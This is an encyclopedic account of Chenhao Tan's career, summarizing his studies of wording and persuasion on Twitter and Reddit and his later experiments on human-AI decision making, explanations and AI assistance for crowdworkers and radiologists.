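# The career and research of Chenhao Tan

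## Tsinghua and Cornell: how language works in online communities, to 2016

Chenhao Tan is a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, where he directs the Chicago Human+AI lab (CHAI). Much of his work concerns human-AI decision making, in which an AI system gives a prediction or advice and a person makes the final decision. Whether people decide better with such a system depends on both its accuracy and how they interpret and weigh its output. Before working on this problem, Tan studied how people influence each other. As a doctoral student at Cornell, he examined the effects of wording on Twitter and Reddit.

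The University of Chicago and the UChicago Data Science Institute (DSI) both list him as an associate professor. His path there:

| Institution | Degree or post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University, Beijing | Bachelor's degrees in computer science and in economics | to 2010 |
| Cornell University | PhD in computer science | 2016 |
| University of Washington | Postdoctoral researcher | one year, from 2016 |
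| University of Colorado Boulder | Assistant professor | three years, to 2020 |
| University of Chicago | Assistant professor, then associate professor | since January 2021 |

His early papers combine natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science in which computers analyze or produce human language, with computational social science, the study of human behavior with large datasets and computational methods. In a 2016 conference tutorial, *Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, two of his Cornell co-authors, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lillian Lee, put the common question as "Why do people do what they do (when other people are involved)?"

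Many of the results below come from a trained classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories from examples whose categories are already known. The researcher turns each text into numbers, called features, such as its length, how many links it contains, and how often a given word occurs. Training then sets a weight for each feature so that the weighted sum separates the known examples as well as possible. The researcher tests the classifier on held-out examples, which were not used in training, because a classifier can do very well on the training examples by fitting their quirks. When two answers are equally common, guessing gets 50 percent right.

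In Tan's later work, an explanation is information shown with an AI prediction to indicate why the system made it. For example, a classifier that flags a hotel review as fake might highlight the words that weighed most in its prediction or show a similar past review. At Cornell, Tan examined model weights himself to learn about people. He later studied what happens when explanations are shown to the person making the decision.

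### From Tsinghua to Lillian Lee's group

Tan studied computer science and economics at Tsinghua and won its prize for best undergraduate thesis in 2010. His adviser at Cornell was Lillian Lee, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Chenhao Tan*. Lee, a professor of computer science and information science, works on NLP and on what language can reveal about social interaction. She co-wrote all three papers below. Yahoo gave Tan a Key Scientific Challenges award in 2012, before any of them appeared.

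Looking back in 2021, in the University of Chicago's *New Asst. Prof. Chenhao Tan Explores The Future of Human-Centered AI*, Tan borrowed the sociologist Duncan Watts's analogy that data on online behavior are "almost like having access to a telescope". His main difficulty was also like an astronomer's, because he could observe but not experiment. He could not assign half of Twitter's users to read one message and half another, so he had to look for cases where people's ordinary behavior had produced something close to an experiment.

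### Two tweets, one link

He found one in a habit of Twitter users. The same account often posts the same link twice, with different text each time. Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, used such pairs to ask whether phrasing alone changes how many people pass a message on. (Bo Pang was at Google.)

In one pair, the broadcaster ABC tweeted the same story about businesses opening on Thanksgiving twice, with different wording. The first tweet, "Workers, families take stand against Thanksgiving hours", got 46 retweets. The second, "Staples, Medieval Times Workers Say Opening Thanksgiving Day Crosses the Line", got 27. Because the account and the story were the same, neither can explain the gap of 19 retweets. Another account in the data, cactus_music, tweeted twice about food trucks and got 2 retweets, then 13. If Tan had compared one of those tweets with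 ABC's first, he could not have told whether ABC got more retweets because of its wording, its following or its subject.

Timing could still affect which tweet in a pair got more retweets. Followers might prefer the first tweet, or might have been asleep when it was posted. Tan and colleagues measured this effect using 632,000 pairs in which the two tweets were identical except for spacing. If only wording mattered, both tweets in these pairs should get the same number of retweets. The counts were close when the second tweet followed within 12 hours and the author had more than 5,000 followers, with a correlation of 0.853, compared with 0.305 for the remaining pairs. The researchers therefore kept only pairs that met both conditions. They then removed the half with the most similar texts and, from the rest, kept the 5 percent at each extreme, where the second tweet got at least 10 more retweets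 than the first or at least 15 fewer. This left 11,404 of the original 1.77 million pairs. A later crawl added 1,770 held-out pairs from a new set of authors.

The last filter left only pairs in which one version had clearly done better, so the accuracy figures probably overstate how well anyone can judge an ordinary tweet.

Even so, people were not very good at this task. The researchers showed 100 pairs of tweets to 106 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked which tweet in each pair others would be more likely to retweet. The average worker was right 61.3 percent of the time. One reached 85 percent, and eight scored below 50 percent.

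The classifier worked on differences. For each feature it took the value in the later tweet minus the value in the earlier one, call it d, and combined these differences into a score:

s = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

The classifier uses logistic regression, which converts the score (plus, usually, a constant) into a probability that the later tweet won, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With 39 hand-designed features plus thousands of single words and two-word sequences, it was right on 66.5 percent of pairs in cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. On the held-out pairs it was right 65.6 percent of the time. That is better than the average worker, though the workers judged a different sample of pairs. The majority vote of the 39 judgments on each pair was more accurate than the classifier, at 73 percent.

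The best argument for pairing tweets is the performance of a classifier trained without pairs. The team trained it on the 10,000 most retweeted and 10,000 least retweeted tweets in their wider collection, and included the author's follower count and the time of posting. It was 98.8 percent accurate on tweets of that kind but only about 55 percent accurate on the controlled pairs, so very little of what it had learned about popularity carried over to phrasing.

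Asking people to retweet worked, as did writing longer and more informative text. Using words typical of Twitter at large and of the author's own past tweets also helped, as did sounding like a New York Times headline. Authors did not always know this. In their second versions they tended to add "you" and to mention other users by name, neither of which helped. These findings are averages, and the ABC pair is an exception, since the losing tweet was longer and named two companies.

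The study reached readers outside computer science. The New York Times built a quiz on the Cornell algorithm, and Fleishman wrote about the quiz in the Daily Dot article *Are you good at Twitter?* The Journalist's Resource passed the findings on to publishers as tips backed by some evidence.

### People who keep moving

Reddit users rarely post in only one of the site's thousands of forums, called subreddits, each of which has its own topic and norms. Most research at the time studied a single community. In *All Who Wander*, Tan and Lee (2015) followed users across communities. Using all 76.6 million posts on the site up to early 2014, they selected the roughly 157,000 users who first posted between 2008 and early 2012 and went on to post at least 50 times.

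Such people kept trying new Reddit forums instead of settling into a few favorites after an early period of exploration. On average they posted in 5 different communities in their first 10 posts, then added about 2.5 new ones with every 10 posts after that, gradually moving toward smaller forums. Computer scientists showed a similar pattern across conferences, with about 5 new venues for every 10 papers, although program committees strongly influence where a person publishes.

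Tan and Lee compared 43,910 users who eventually stopped posting with 75,708 who stayed, and found that the two groups already differed in their first 10 posts. Surprisingly, those who left often resembled the most active users more than the least active ones. Tan and Lee guessed that these people were trying hard to stay engaged but did not explore widely enough to find forums they liked, though the data cannot test this. They suggested that sites might recommend new communities more actively. Users also wrote differently in different communities, even after Tan and Lee excluded topic words.

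Meta's *Fellows* page has Tan among the 2015 recipients of the company's fellowship for doctoral students, then the Facebook Fellowship, in data science.

### What changes a mind on ChangeMyView

To study persuasion, Tan needed people who would report when they had changed their minds, because a retweet shows only that a message spread. Users of Reddit's ChangeMyView forum do this. A user posts an opinion, with at least 500 characters of reasoning, and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers with the Greek letter delta and explains why.

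In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Vlad Niculae, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, all at Cornell, treated each delta as marking a successful argument. They trained on 18,363 discussions from January 2013 to early May 2015 and held out 2,263 from the following four months.

Factors other than language were also linked to success. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two to arrive were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth, and arriving early helped first-time visitors too. Challengers who had a short exchange with the poster were more likely to succeed, but after five rounds they had almost no chance. About 70 percent of posters did not change their view.

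To get at language, the researchers again built pairs. For each argument that won a delta, they looked in the same discussion for the losing argument that was closest to it in vocabulary. Their measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one reply has 40 distinct words, the other 60, and they share 20, then J = 20/80 = 0.25. Close matches were meant to keep the content roughly steady while the manner varied. One pair answered a poster who thought drivers should choose their own speed unless they were being reckless. The first challenger raised three objections, about who defines recklessness, how drivers would judge when to pass, and how courts would assign fault. The second focused on the danger of fast and slow cars sharing a road, and asked the poster to imagine coming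 up at 65 behind someone doing 40. The second challenger, whose reply was also longer, won the delta.

This procedure gave 3,456 pairs for training and 807 held out. One set of features described the reply by itself, including its length, links, hedges such as "it could be the case", and the emotional intensity of its words. The other set, called interplay, measured how much the reply's words overlapped with those of the original post, separately for content words and for stopwords, which are grammatical words like "the" and "of".

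Interplay mattered most. By itself, it gave 65.1 percent accuracy on the held-out pairs, compared with 59.6 percent for the baseline, and adding the other features improved accuracy only slightly. Successful replies used content words that differed more from the poster's own, which may mean they brought in something new. They also had more links and calmer language.

Choosing the longer reply in each pair was right about 60 percent of the time, and a longer text has more of nearly everything in it. To control for length, the team cut the longer reply to the length of the shorter one and reran the comparison. Accuracy based on word count necessarily fell to 50 percent, while accuracy based on interplay stayed about 14 points higher. The differences in content words, links and calmness also remained.

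Another finding reversed when the replies were shortened. Winning replies matched the poster's stopwords more closely in the full text, which suggests a similar style, but less closely in the shortened text. Tan and colleagues warn that truncation discards much of the text, so the reversal does not refute the original pattern. Still, the University of Chicago's 2021 profile overstated the evidence when it described the study as showing that arguments in the original poster's style were more persuasive.

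The team also tried to predict from the original post alone whether its author would change their mind. Posters who wrote "I" were more open to persuasion than those who wrote "we", but the best model did only slightly better than guessing. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen persuadable post above a randomly chosen resistant one, was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Human annotators did no better than guessing on an easier, paired version of the task.

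None of this shows that a writer who adds links or uses calmer language will change more minds, and Tan and his coauthors expressly decline to make causal claims. Unlike the Twitter pairs, which held the writer constant, the ChangeMyView pairs generally compare replies from different people, though they hold the listener and the topic roughly constant. Someone who cites sources may also know more about the subject, and that knowledge could be what persuades. One finding hints at this. Members who had made many attempts succeeded more often, yet the success rate of frequent challengers did not rise over time, so practice is not the obvious reason (although they may have moved on to harder cases). The correlations do show regularities in how successful arguments look, strong enough to pick the winner in new discussions about two times in three, among people who have volunteered to have their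 minds changed.

The press was less careful. Swanson (2016) covered the study in the Independent that February under the headline *How to convince someone to change their mind, according to science*, which reads as if the article will give instructions.

Tan's team released the data, and other researchers used it. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) used the same discussions seven years later, when the forum had grown from about 211,000 subscribers to more than 3 million users. Tan returned to ChangeMyView in 2019 with Lee, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Kumar Bhargav Srinivasan to study what happens after moderators remove a comment, according to the publication list of his lab, ChicagoHAI.

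He completed his PhD in 2016 with the dissertation *Computational Approaches to Understanding Human Behavior from Online Social Interactions* (Tan, 2016). Its subtitle, *Language and Communities*, matches the division of his papers between work on wording and persuasion and work on movement between forums. That year he also attended the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where young researchers meet winners of the major prizes in mathematics and computer science. Webis lists a paper he published the same year with Isabel Kloumann, Jon Kleinberg and Lee on Polymath, a site where mathematicians work on hard problems together in public.

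## Washington and Colorado: from online language to decisions made with AI, 2016 to 2020

Tan spent the year after his PhD as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington. His main collaborator there was probably Noah A. Smith, an NLP researcher. ChicagoHAI lists six papers from 2018 and 2019 that the two wrote with others. Some continued his work from Cornell, including one on which lines from presidential debates the media choose to highlight and one on the persuasive skill of online debaters. Another, on creative writing, explored whether a program could help the writer, which was a new question for Tan.

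In 2017 he became an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder, where he increasingly studied questions of this kind. The university's Institute of Cognitive Science lists him as a former fellow and affiliated faculty member. His first doctoral students included Vivian Lai, who led the experiments on hotel reviews described below. Lai later worked at Visa Research and is now a senior applied scientist at Microsoft.

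### Writing with a machine in the loop

In the writing study, *Creative Writing with a Machine in the Loop* (2018), Clark, Ross and colleagues built two programs that suggest content to writers. They were motivated partly by the fact that machines could already predict better than people which message would get more retweets, as Tan's classifier had at Cornell, so an algorithm might also give writers useful ideas.

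They called the arrangement "machine in the loop" because the person leads and the machine offers suggestions. In the more familiar "human in the loop" setup, people help the machine, for instance by labeling examples that are difficult for it.

People using the story program saw a New Yorker cartoon without its caption and wrote ten sentences about it. For each even-numbered sentence, the program put a complete suggested sentence into the text box, and they could keep, edit or delete it. The suggestions came from a neural language model, which builds a sentence by repeatedly picking a likely next word. Clark and colleagues had trained it on 390 adventure novels.

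The slogan program was less intrusive. Writers typed a draft and some keywords, and could then press a button at any time to get up to three alternatives. The program took quotations from Wikiquote, removed the content words and filled the gaps with new ones. The slogans were for a food packaging tool, the film *Her* and a campaign against testing cosmetics on animals.

Thirty-six people took part. For each task, nine wrote with the machine and nine alone. Everyone wrote three pieces, and nine Mechanical Turk workers judged each piece. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

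| | Stories, alone | Stories, with machine | Slogans, alone | Slogans, with machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers' satisfaction | 5.03 | 4.59 | 4.07 | 5.22 |
| Creativity, according to writers | 5.30 | 4.30 | 3.93 | 4.48 |
| Creativity, according to judges | 4.87 | 4.84 | 4.37 | 3.84 |

Story writers thought their work was less creative when the machine helped them, but the judges saw almost no difference. Slogan writers were happier with what they wrote using the machine, but the judges found those slogans less creative. Writers' ratings of their own creativity correlated only weakly with the judges' ratings, at 0.08 for stories and 0.13 for slogans.

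The comparison is rough because the groups were small and, by chance, eight of the nine most experienced writers were in the groups that worked alone.

The story writers all found the suggestions very random, and most of them ignored the majority. Some used the early suggestions, before they had settled on a plot. One slogan writer complained that a phrase like "end animal harm" produced suggestions about harming animals. Of the 18 people who used the programs, 12 said they would use them again, but nine of those 12 would do so only if the suggestions improved. Language models have improved greatly since then, but writers may still misjudge how much the suggestions add to their work.

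### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Help with writing a slogan is hard to evaluate because there is no single correct slogan. Tan's next experiments used a task with right answers. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to decide whether a hotel review was genuine or fake.

The reviews came from earlier research by Myle Ott and colleagues, who had collected 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and paid Mechanical Turk workers to write 800 more about imagined stays. Lai and Tan trained a linear classifier (a weighted sum, like the one for retweets) on 80 percent of the reviews. It correctly labeled 87 percent of the other 320 as genuine or fake.

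They then recruited 80 workers for each of nine versions of the test, 720 people in all. Each worker practiced on three reviews and then judged 20, with a small bonus for every correct answer. The versions differed in what the workers saw from the model:

| Help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Explanations without the predicted label | slightly higher |
| Predicted label ("genuine" or "deceptive") | 61.9% |
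| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap of important words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Model alone | 87.0% |

Without help, people did about as well as guessing. Explanations alone barely changed that, perhaps because Lai and Tan highlighted the ten words with the largest weights without showing whether each pointed toward "genuine" or "deceptive", which could have given away the prediction. A worker could see that "my" mattered, but not which label it supported. The small improvement may have come from the practice reviews rather than the explanations. One worker noticed that a fake practice review was full of "my" and "I", and looked for the same thing later. Showing other workers the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one from the training data did not produce a statistically significant improvement.

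The label, by contrast, is useful even to someone who understands nothing about the model, because anyone who always copies it will be right 87 percent of the time.

It is possible to estimate how much of the improvement was copying. In the version with the label and a heatmap, where darker shading marks more important words, workers agreed with the model on 78.7 percent of reviews. Suppose they had agreed at that rate regardless of whether the model was right. They would have been correct when they followed a right prediction or overruled a wrong one:

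0.87 × 0.787 + 0.13 × 0.213 ≈ 0.712

Their actual accuracy was 72.5 percent, only about one point higher, so nearly all of it can be explained by how often they followed the model rather than by their knowing when to follow it. In all five versions that included a label, workers followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

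The label reduces human control, because people become more accurate on this task mainly by deferring more. The most accurate person would always defer and decide nothing. Lai and Tan did not want people to defer completely. They argued that a government should not have the power to block information automatically, and noted a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a score from COMPAS, a program that assesses the risk of reoffending, should not determine how severe a sentence is.

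They saw explanations as a possible compromise, because the label with a heatmap worked almost as well as the label with a claim of high accuracy, and seemed to put less pressure on people. But part of the heatmap's effect came from having any highlights at all. Workers followed the model 73.4 percent of the time when random words were highlighted, significantly more than when they saw the label alone. The real heatmap had a larger effect, so the choice of words mattered too.

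Accuracy figures had a similar effect. Workers who read that the model was about 50 percent accurate, which would make it useless, trusted it more than workers who read nothing about its accuracy. When Lai and Tan added the explanation "correct 5 out of 10 times", the extra trust largely disappeared.

### Teaching people the patterns

People who could not make sense of the highlights during the test might have needed training first. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) wrote short tutorials and tested them in three experiments with 480 workers each. The title refers to a pattern in the model, in which the word "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review, apparently because people who imagine a stay name the city instead of particular places in it.

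In the first experiment, workers took a tutorial and then judged reviews without help. Some read guidelines from research papers, such as that fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel, like a husband or a business trip. Others worked through ten reviews and saw the model's answers and highlights. Accuracy rose to only about 60 percent. Examples chosen by an algorithm worked no better than random ones. Even so, 74 percent of the workers who took a tutorial called it useful.

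In interviews with 16 graduate students, all 12 who had studied the selected examples were confused about why the model treated certain words as deceptive or genuine. Some just memorized the words, including one who recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive."

In the second experiment, everyone took a tutorial but received different help during the test. Highlights in a single color made no significant difference. Highlights in green for genuine and red for deceptive raised accuracy to about 70 percent, and adding the predicted label brought no significant further gain. Lai and colleagues took this to mean that trained people can do well with colored highlights alone and so keep more control. This is only partly convincing, because someone who sees eight red words and two green ones can make a good guess at the label. Lai and Tan's earlier highlights had not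 shown which label each word supported for that reason.

Of the 320 people who had colored highlights, 26 beat the model on their own 20 reviews, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. With so few reviews each, some of the 26 were probably lucky.

The third experiment compared the linear classifier with a more complex model, the neural network BERT. BERT was more accurate by itself, at 90.9 percent against 86.3 percent, but people did better with highlights from the linear classifier. The most accurate model may therefore not be the one that best helps people make accurate decisions.

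Lai and colleagues suggested that it is harder to give people useful explanations in tasks like this one. People can easily check a program that recognizes objects in photographs, because they already do that well themselves. But a program that detects fake reviews, or predicts who will commit a crime while on bail, may find patterns that people have never noticed, and pointing to a word does not tell them why it matters. Tan returned to this problem in Chicago with a theory of how people interpret explanations.

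The hotel task also gave people little chance to improve on the model's predictions. The training and test reviews came from the same collection, so the model's patterns worked well on the test reviews and overruling it was usually a mistake. In reviews of New York hotels, however, "Chicago" might only be a comparison with another city, and a person could catch the model's error.

### Which tasks people would hand over

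In the hotel experiments, the researchers decided how much the machine would do. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked people how much they wanted it to do. They chose 100 tasks from research, the media and everyday life, from diagnosing cancer to cleaning the house, and looked at four factors that might explain the answers:

- motivation: whether the person enjoys the task, values it or wants to master it
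- difficulty: the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill it takes, and confidence that a person can do it
- risk: how likely failure is, how much harm it would do, and whether someone must answer for it
- trust: whether the AI seems capable and aligned with the person's interests, and whether the person needs to understand its reasons

The sample was 992 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. Each rated one task and then chose among four arrangements: no AI, a person leading with AI help, AI leading with human help, or full automation. About half imagined doing the task themselves. The rest imagined asking someone else, such as a doctor, to do it, and did not answer the questions about motivation.

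The most popular choice was a person leading with AI help. Few people chose full automation, and no task's average was closest to that option. On a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (full automation), explaining a cancer diagnosis and treatment to a patient averaged 1.4, diagnosing flu 2.4, and scheduling an important business meeting 3.0. People saw little risk in having AI read a bedtime story to their child, but they wanted to do it themselves, and the task averaged 1.8.

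Trust had the strongest correlation with willingness to delegate. Willingness's correlation with belief in the AI's ability was 0.52 among people who imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 among those who imagined asking someone else. People were less willing to delegate tasks that required social skill or creativity. Needing to understand the AI's reasons had no significant correlation with willingness to delegate, although much research on explanations assumes that understanding matters for trust.

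The link between trust and delegation is less informative than it looks, because agreeing that an AI can "reliably complete the task" is already close to agreeing to delegate it. The averages for single tasks are also unreliable, since each comes from four or five people who often disagreed. Lubars and Tan measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Alpha was 0.06 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.17 when they imagined asking someone else.

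The answers also reflect attitudes in the late 2010s, before ChatGPT and the widespread use of large language models. Anyone asked about a breakup, for example, had to imagine an AI that could help, whereas today's chatbots readily discuss breakups. Lubars and Tan expected preferences to change and presented their results partly as a baseline for tracking those changes.

### Grants, a course and the move to Chicago

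The National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Tan a CAREER award, its best-known grant for early-career faculty, for a project on how people give and interpret explanations. The University of Colorado Boulder announced the award in April 2020 in *Bridging the gap between AI and humans*. CAREER awards usually provide about $500,000 over five years. A March 2021 University of Chicago article about six other new CAREER winners mentions that Tan had received the award shortly before he arrived there.

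His proposal combined the two halves of his work. He planned to start with explanations in which people point out what makes an argument persuasive, a subject close to his study of ChangeMyView, and to build algorithms that learn from them. He also hypothesized that people who saw even a crude explanation from a model could come up with a better one and perhaps spot the model's weaknesses.

The project also included plans for an interdisciplinary course and for student projects using data from Woot Math, a local education company. Tan was already teaching a course on the subject that spring, and its materials are online as BoulderDS's *Human-centered Machine Learning* (2020).

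The University of Chicago lists other honors from these years. In 2017, Tan received a postdoctoral research award and a grant of computer hardware from NVIDIA. In 2018, he received an NSF grant for work on big data and a research gift from Facebook, and shared a best paper award at an NLP workshop with Smith and three others. He received two more NSF grants in 2019, one for research on detecting deception, and awards from IBM, Amazon and Salesforce in 2020. The university also lists an NSF CRII award, which helps new faculty start their research, but doesn't give the year.

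Tan moved to Chicago in January 2021. One of his doctoral students, who had spent a year in Boulder, transferred to the University of Chicago and joined his lab.

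## Chicago: the Human+AI lab and its work on explanations, 2021 to 2024

At the University of Chicago, Tan became an assistant professor of computer science and data science, with an appointment at the Harris School of Public Policy that included teaching in its master's program in computational analysis and public policy. He told the university that his work was "fundamentally about people" and that he wanted to connect computer science with its strengths in economics, policy and other social sciences. He was thinking of decisions such as setting bail or choosing a medical treatment, which one person often makes with very little help. He argued that if researchers could learn how to assist one such person well, AI could give the same help to everyone who makes these decisions.

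He was an assistant professor in February 2024, when he gave the talk *Human-centered AI* (Tan, 2024) in his department. The university has since promoted him.

According to its GitHub page, his new lab, the Chicago Human+AI Lab (CHAI), aimed to find out how people and AI can work together through explanations and to build robust models that can discover insights in data. Its early members included the postdoctoral researcher Shi Feng, the doctoral students Han Liu and Chacha Chen, and the master's student Yizhou Tian. Liu had worked on the hotel review tutorials in Colorado, and Chen is now at Microsoft AI.

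### What a person must know to use an explanation

Experiments on explanations had produced mixed results, including Tan's own with hotel reviews, where people mostly became more accurate by following the model more often. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, developed a theory of why. They reviewed 32 studies that had measured how well people understood a model or a task, and found that every measure concerned at least one of three things. For a case X, such as a hotel review, these are:

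- the true answer, f(X), for example whether the review is really fake
- the model's prediction, g(X)
- the model's error, z(X), which is 1 if f(X) ≠ g(X) and 0 otherwise

When there are only two possible answers, anyone who knows the model's prediction and whether it is wrong also knows the true answer. A person who can see the prediction therefore only has to judge whether it is wrong.

A typical explanation cannot settle that question because it is computed from the model. A heatmap of important words contains information about g, but nothing about f that g lacks. Chen and colleagues also assume that the prediction is the model's best, so the explanation cannot contain a clue that would have improved it. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can do no better than copy the prediction, so that person and the AI can never achieve complementary performance, in which the two together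 are more accurate than either alone. To be more accurate than the model, a person needs some knowledge of their own, which Chen and colleagues call task-specific intuition.

Their example is an alien who has to sort news articles by topic but understands no human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with sports, and can better guess what the model will predict next time. But it still can't tell whether the article is about sports.

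A person with relevant knowledge can use the same highlight to judge whether the model should consider that fact at all, and whether the fact supports the model's conclusion. For instance, someone who knows that educated people tend to reoffend less has reason to doubt a prediction of reoffending based on a defendant's long education. An explanation can also teach people something. Seeing "Chicago" highlighted, for example, might lead them to work out why the word is a sign of a fake review. But intuition can mislead, and a reader who dismissed the word as irrelevant would have overruled correct predictions.

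A prediction made with 55 percent confidence is more likely to be wrong than one made with 95 percent only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy, and someone has to compare predictions with true answers to establish that. So a confidence score is not a counterexample to the theory, even though a program can compute it from the model alone. Chen and colleagues recommend adding information from such comparisons to explanations, for example how often the model is right when "Chicago" is one of its main reasons.

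The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. It is useful in practice because it requires researchers to state what knowledge they expect people to bring, instead of testing one explanation after another and hoping that accuracy rises.

In an experiment, the team varied that knowledge. They recruited 242 people on Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked them to guess from a profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave only age and education, and described either a person in their twenties with a master's degree or a person in their late forties with only a middle school education. The model was fictitious, so the researchers could choose its predictions and which of the two facts the explanation marked as important.

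For 106 of the participants, they replaced the words "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B", which gave these participants little basis for intuition. This group agreed with the model 70.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.3 percent for the 136 who saw the real names.

This gap depends on the mix of predictions. Half of them were deliberately implausible, such as a low income for the person with the master's degree. Seventy of the participants who saw the real names believed, as expected, that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with about 87 percent of the plausible predictions and 24 percent of the implausible ones. If the model had made fewer implausible predictions, people with intuitions might well have agreed with it more than people without them.

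Comparing cases with the same prediction is a better test of the explanations. When the prediction was plausible, those 70 people agreed with it 90.7 percent of the time if the explanation pointed to education, and 83.6 percent of the time if it pointed to age, which implied that younger people earn more. The effect is modest but statistically significant. The experiment could measure agreement but not accuracy, because the profiles were invented. Chen and colleagues also say that it does not directly test their theorems.

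The paper won the best paper award at a 2022 workshop on human-machine collaboration at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, according to the website of Chen, its joint first author. That year Tan was one of seven NLP researchers to receive a Google Research Scholar award, according to the University of Chicago's *Faculty Bill Fefferman and Chenhao Tan Receive Google Research Scholar Awards*. His project was to make language models harder to trick by showing more clearly how they arrive at their outputs.

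### Similar cases, as people see them

Most people can judge whether two pictures look alike, so even a beginner can use a similar past case as an explanation. But the cases a computer rates as similar may not look similar to a person. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to match human judgments of similarity more closely.

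An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers and treats two pictures as similar if their lists are close together. Ordinary training arranges these lists in whatever way best separates the classes, so the picture closest to a given moth may look nothing like it to a person. A second model, trained only on human judgments, could find a better match, but presenting that match as a reason for the classifier's prediction would be misleading because the classifier would not have relied on the resemblance. Liu and colleagues wanted a single model that could both classify pictures and find matches that people would see as similar.

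They showed crowdworkers a reference picture and two candidates, and asked which candidate looked more like the reference. Eighty people made 4,000 such judgments about butterflies and moths, and 100 people made 2,000 about chest X-rays. Each judgment gives a triplet of pictures: the reference r, the chosen candidate p and the rejected candidate n. If d is the distance between two pictures' lists of numbers, the triplet loss is

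loss = max(d(r, p) − d(r, n) + 1, 0)

Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, which reaches zero when the rejected picture is at least 1 unit farther from the reference than the chosen one. If the chosen picture is at distance 2 and the rejected one at 2.5, the loss is 2 − 2.5 + 1 = 0.5, so training still adjusts the model even though the two pictures are already in the right order. If the distances were swapped, the loss would be 1.5. Liu and colleagues gave this loss the same weight as the usual classification loss, so the model learned both to classify the pictures and to arrange them by how similar people judged them to be.

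The triplets might have helped just by giving the model more information about the correct classes. To check this, the team ran a simulation with two fictional insect species and a simulated person. Triplets made from the class labels alone lowered the simulated person's accuracy from 89.7 to 72.3 percent. When both candidates came from the same class, so the choice between them revealed nothing about the label, accuracy rose to 96.0 percent.

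In the experiments with real people, participants saw a new picture next to one example from each class, without the model's prediction, and chose a class. Their accuracy depended on how the system had picked the examples:

| Examples shown | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays (normal or pneumonia) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Closest, according to an ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
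| Closest, according to the model trained on human judgments | 95.3% | 79.1% |

For the insects, the ordinary classifier's examples were worse than random ones. The reason the new examples worked so well is less clear. When other participants compared the two systems' examples from the correct class, they preferred the new system's only 53 percent of the time for insects and showed no significant preference for X-rays. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the example of the other class, which this comparison left out.

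The team also tried showing the most similar example from the predicted class and the least similar one from the other class. This raised accuracy on X-rays to 90.0 percent, but Liu and colleagues don't recommend it, because it pushes people toward the prediction even when it's wrong. They used it only to test how well the model had learned how people judge similarity.

The participants had no medical training, so 79.1 percent is impressive for them but is little evidence of how doctors would perform. Radiologists already know what pneumonia looks like and may notice features that crowdworkers would miss, so the crowdworkers' judgments of similarity could be the wrong ones to teach the model. An ordinary classifier alone was right on 97.3 percent of the X-rays, so a hospital that cared only about accuracy on such images would have no reason to leave the decision to an assisted beginner.

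### Eight radiologists and an AI

The lab later tested AI assistance on specialists, though not with the similar-case system. For *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight practicing radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy to look for prostate cancer in MRI scans. The task is difficult even for experienced radiologists, who often disagree with each other.

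In the first round, each radiologist diagnosed 75 patients alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. At least 30 days later, they diagnosed 100 patients, including 50 of the same ones, with the prediction visible from the start. Before this second round, they saw how accurate they and the AI had been, separately and together. Biopsies provided the correct answers.

| Accuracy | First round | Second round |
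|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 63.2% | not measured |
| Radiologists with AI | 66.2% | 69.6% |
| AI alone | 69.3% | 76.0% |
| Majority vote of the eight radiologists with AI | 73.3% | 75.0% |

The AI helped the radiologists, but they did no better than the AI alone in the first round and significantly worse than it in the second. Scores were higher in the second round because it included different patients. On the 50 patients who appeared in both rounds, the radiologists with AI scored 65.7 percent the first time and 64.7 percent the second, so neither the feedback nor the earlier display made them more accurate.

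Chen and colleagues blame under-reliance, meaning that the radiologists followed the AI too rarely. In the first round, the radiologists' initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 181 of 600 readings, and they switched to the AI's in only 37. They were right in 78 percent of the readings where they switched and in 44 percent (64 of 144) of those where they kept their own diagnosis. Switching in all 144 would have made 80 correct, a gain of 16, or less than three percentage points over the whole round. Their reluctance therefore did some harm, but the AI's advice was not much better than their own judgment in the cases where they rejected it.

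The figures on past performance did not persuade them either. They rated the AI's accuracy at 2.4 out of 5 after the first round and 2.1 after the second. Some of their complaints were specific, for example that it did poorly on tumors in the transition zone, the inner part of the prostate.

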